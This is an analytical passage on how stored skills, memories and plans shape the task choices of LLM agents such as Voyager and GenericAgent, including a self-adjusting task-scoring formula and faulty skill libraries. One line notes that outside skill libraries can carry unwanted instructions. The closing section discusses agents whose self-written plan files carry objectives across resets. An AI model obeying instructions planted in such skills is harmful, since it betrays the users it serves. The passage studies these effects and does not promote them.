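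Their methods might stay different for longer. Neither shovel program works among the birches, so GPT-4 has to repair both. If the repaired programs accept any wood and the harness retrieves them next time, that difference disappears too.

A simple model shows how much early luck could matter without a preference for novelty. Suppose an agent starts with one mining skill and one farming skill, and each new task adds a skill. The agent picks the type of task with probability proportional to the number of skills it has of that type. In this model, known as Pólya's urn, the share of mining skills eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Half of such agents would end up with at least three-quarters of their skills in one type. An agent that always chose the type with fewer skills would stay close to an even split. Voyager's request for diverse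 discoveries is more like this second rule.

### GenericAgent: choosing tasks from a tree of skills

Stored skills affect tasks much more directly in GenericAgent, a system from 2026. It works on an ordinary computer rather than in Minecraft, browsing the web, editing files and running programs. It keeps its skills in a tree, with categories such as web automation and data processing, and counts how often it uses each one.

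When nobody is using GenericAgent, a script can prompt it to explore. If it has no tasks waiting, it scores possible ones by this formula:

S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2N

B stands for breadth, D for depth, U for usefulness and N for novelty. A language model estimates U and N on a scale from 1 to 10, while the other two come from the tree:

B = 10 × max(0, 1 − n / (n̄ + 1))

D = 10 × u / (uₘₐₓ + 1)

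Here n is the number of skills in the task's category, and n̄ is the average number per category. u is the number of times the agent has used the skill that the task would improve, and uₘₐₓ is the count for its most-used skill. Breadth therefore favours categories with few skills, and depth favours skills that the agent already uses often.

For example, suppose the average category has 7 skills and the agent has used its favourite skill 19 times. It has 2 data-processing skills and 12 web skills. These invented candidates are equally useful and novel:

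| Possible task | B | D | U | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a data-processing skill used once | 7.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 5.15 |
| Improve a web skill used 18 times | 0 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4.60 |

The data-processing task wins. If the agent had 8 data-processing skills and the average were still 7, that task's breadth score would fall to 0 and its total to 2.9, so the web task would win under the same instruction and formula.

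Depth makes a practised skill more likely to be practised again, a little like drawing a colour from Pólya's urn. Breadth counteracts this and starts with more weight. Each task list must also cover at least four categories, so the design mostly resists narrow specialization.

GenericAgent can adjust the four weights it uses to score tasks. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the result fewer than three times in 30 days, the system takes 10 percent off the weight of the component that contributed most to the score. If a task scored below 5 but the agent used the result more than five times, the system adds 10 percent to that weight. It then rescales all four weights to add up to 1, so a single cut would take breadth from 0.3 to about 0.28.

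Adjusting the four criteria is a small step towards an agent that can revise its own standard for choosing tasks, which Voyager can't do. But the developers chose the criteria and the rule for adjusting them, and much of the evidence about which skills get used depends on what people ask the agent to do.

GenericAgent's developers measured how stored procedures affected its token use, but not how they affected its choice of tasks. Over nine rounds of similar research tasks on GitHub, token use fell from 222,203 to 23,010 as the agent wrote down a procedure and later turned it into code. The developers didn't test what the agent would choose without the breadth and depth scores, and they say they don't have enough long-term data to show that adjusting the weights works. The formula shows that skills affect which tasks GenericAgent chooses, but not how large the effect is in practice.

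### What one life leaves to the next

Su and colleagues measured an effect of memory on where Minecraft agents went, but the memory consisted of images rather than skills. On the diamond task, agents chose a new destination in 17 percent of turns in which they opened an old image, compared with 7 percent of turns in which they opened none. The new destination was within eight blocks of where the agent had recorded the image in 42 of 48 cases (88 percent), compared with about 37 percent expected by chance.

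Su and colleagues conclude that retrieving an image of a place causes the agent to choose it as a destination. But an agent may retrieve a picture of a cave because it is already considering going back there. Showing agents old images at random would test whether the images themselves affect where the agents go.

The same experiments also include good examples of skills with lasting effects. Su and colleagues define a life as the time from a player's first appearance to its death. After a death, the inventory and any changes to the world reset, but the agent keeps its folder of notes and procedures.

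In one life, an agent placed two blocks over lava by hand and then wrote a procedure called bridge_north, which adds one block to a bridge while the player sneaks. It called the procedure three times before it died. In the next life it called it nine times without losing any health, and the bridge reached a lava pool where the agent later mined obsidian, the material for a Nether portal. An agent without the procedure might have built the same bridge by hand or gone somewhere else.

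The agent traced its earlier death in lava to an inherited procedure called level_step and disabled that procedure. It had released the sneak key, which stops a player from walking off an edge while held down. Voyager's published loop has no step for withdrawing a bad skill, so a similar program could stay in its library indefinitely.

Another record shows the agent developing a routine for a particular spruce tree near its starting point. On the first attempt, it broke six leaf blocks before it found that the trunk was to its left. On the second, it ran a short sequence of commands with a turn partway through, which its notes later listed as verified twice.

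### Mistakes that stay in the store

Voyager's self-verification can wrongly accept a program, which is harder to correct than wrongly rejecting one. GPT-4 may retry a failed task, but it has little reason to repeat one on the completed list. The agent may therefore not discover the fault until another program calls the faulty program.

Faulty skills do more damage when other skills depend on them. If 77 percent of stored programs work and their faults are independent, a new program that calls three of them has a 46 percent chance of calling only working ones.

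Deleting a bad entry from an agent's memory may not get rid of the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle called error reproduction, in which an agent draws a faulty rule from its experience, acts on it, and then draws the same rule again from the record of its actions. For example, a Minecraft agent might wrongly note that shovels require acacia. It then gathers only acacia, and its shovels turn out fine. Even if somebody deletes the note, a long record of acacia shovels still seems to support the rule.

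One solution is to store only what the agent did and how it turned out, and to write new guidance for each task. Among the designs compared, this one had the highest overall success rate on new tasks and used the fewest model calls on average.

By contrast, Li's survey, which covers papers up to May 2026, finds that agents usually do better when they turn experience into lasting skills than when they only summarize it at the time of use. Li adds that the result is clearest when tasks stay fairly stable. Both findings could be right if it is safe to keep a well-tested program but risky to keep a general rule based on a few successes. Voyager's programs fall between these two cases because each has passed a check, but usually in only one situation.

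*Skill-V* (2026) tries to find and repair faulty skills. When a skill's own test of success does not match what happened in the environment, the system uses the case as a counterexample to revise the skill. It saves only revisions that pass a deterministic check. A simple version of this check in Voyager could compare the agent's inventory before and after each program runs. Rotten flesh from an earlier fight would then no longer count as evidence that the agent had killed a zombie.

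### Keeping a library usable

A library can also become harder to use as it grows, even if every skill in it works. In one experiment that Li describes, agents chose the right skill 96 to 98 percent of the time from libraries of 16 or 32 skills. Their accuracy fell to 92 percent with 64 skills, 78 percent with 128 and 64 percent with 256. The problem is less severe for Voyager because it can store at most 160 skills in a 160-iteration run and retrieves five at a time, but it could still have trouble in a much longer run.

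Limiting the library's size can make agents lose useful skills. The agents in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) deleted their least-used skills when their libraries were full. When their tasks changed from geometry to number theory, new skills gradually replaced useful geometry skills. This is a kind of forgetting, even though the model's weights didn't change. Voyager's published design has no size limit, but new skills can still displace an old one from the top five it retrieves.

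Maintaining the skill library seems to help. AutoRefine, one of the systems in Li's survey, regularly removes weak skills and merges similar ones. Without this maintenance, its success rate in a travel-planning test fell from 35.6 to 31.1 percent, the library grew to about 4.5 times its size with maintenance, and a measure of how much of the library the agent used fell from 0.71 to 0.08. Li rates the overall evidence for maintenance one grade below the strongest.

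Being strict about what enters the skill library also helps. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first works out whether a success came from a stored skill, the agent's own exploration or something in the environment. It lets only successful, reusable discoveries change the library, and merges evidence for the same lesson into one edit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, this raised GPT-5.4 mini's score slightly, from 51.7 to 52.8 percent. A simpler method that turned finished runs into skills without this analysis lowered the score to 47.6 percent.

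Even carefully selected skills can lower performance. When Liu, Yang and colleagues gave the stronger GPT-5.5 access to a curated library of 10,000 open-source skills, its score fell from 79.8 to 78.1 percent overall and from 72.1 to 62.1 percent on the hardest tasks. Skills from outsiders can also contain unwanted instructions.

A messy skill library could also distort GenericAgent's choice of tasks. Five copies of the same skill would make a category seem to contain more skills than it does, which would lower its breadth score and lead the agent to practise something else. People still have to merge redundant categories and remove outdated tools by hand.

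### Habits, path dependence and goals

A stored skill could leave an agent with a habit without giving it a goal. The distinction is easier to see with a test for each:

| | What it is | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A tendency to reuse a method in similar situations | Make the method useless and see whether the agent keeps trying it |
| Path dependence | An effect of early events on what the agent can do or does later | Give identical agents different starts, then put them in the same situation |
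| Goal | An outcome that the agent keeps pursuing, by new means if necessary | Block the usual means, or take away the instruction |

Psychologists use a version of the first test on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat keeps pressing the lever when no food comes out, it is probably acting from habit.

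The evidence that stored skills create habits is fairly good, because agents tend to follow the examples they retrieve. Voyager's acacia shovel looks like a weak habit of this kind, since feedback from a failed attempt can lead GPT-4 to change the code. The agent that disabled level_step dropped a bad method altogether. Path dependence follows from how both Voyager and GenericAgent work, but nobody seems to have run the two-starts experiment on either.

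The case for a lasting goal is much weaker. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, define a skill partly by a condition that determines when to use it:

A(xₜ, g) → {0, 1}

Here xₜ is the agent's state, g is its current goal, and the skill runs when A is 1. This definition makes the goal an input to the skill, so the goal has to come from outside it. For example, craftStoneShovel does nothing until another part of the system calls it, although its intended effect, producing a shovel, is a bit like a small goal of its own.

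A Voyager skill library can be used elsewhere without the goal of exploring. AutoGPT could use the same programs for its own tasks, and so can a user who only wants a compass.

If two Voyager agents exchanged skill libraries just before the harness asked for a new task, and nothing else changed, GPT-4 would receive the same request as before, so the probability of each possible task would stay the same. The exchange could affect later tasks only by changing what the agents managed to do. If two GenericAgents exchanged their trees, their next tasks could change immediately, but both would still judge tasks by breadth, depth, usefulness and novelty.

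Stored plans are different because they can carry an objective forward. Badhe and colleagues treat plans as temporary, single-use notes, but an agent with access to files can save them. GenericAgent writes a list of tasks in one session and starts on it in the next. Su and colleagues' agents keep a file with the current plan and the reasons for it. The harness shows them this file on every turn, and the file remains after the context is cleared or the player dies. A line such as "finish the bridge, then mine obsidian" could therefore direct a model that has no other record of having made the plan.

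The agent's plan is much closer to a lasting goal than a program for placing blocks is. But Su and colleagues' harness also lists the assigned milestones on every turn and flags the first one the agent hasn't reached, so the agent would probably have kept working towards the dragon even if its plan had been blank.

A better test would remove the milestones after the agent dies and leave only the agent's own files. If the agent then returned to the bridge and continued towards the obsidian, its notes would be serving the same purpose as Voyager's standing instruction, except that the agent could rewrite them.
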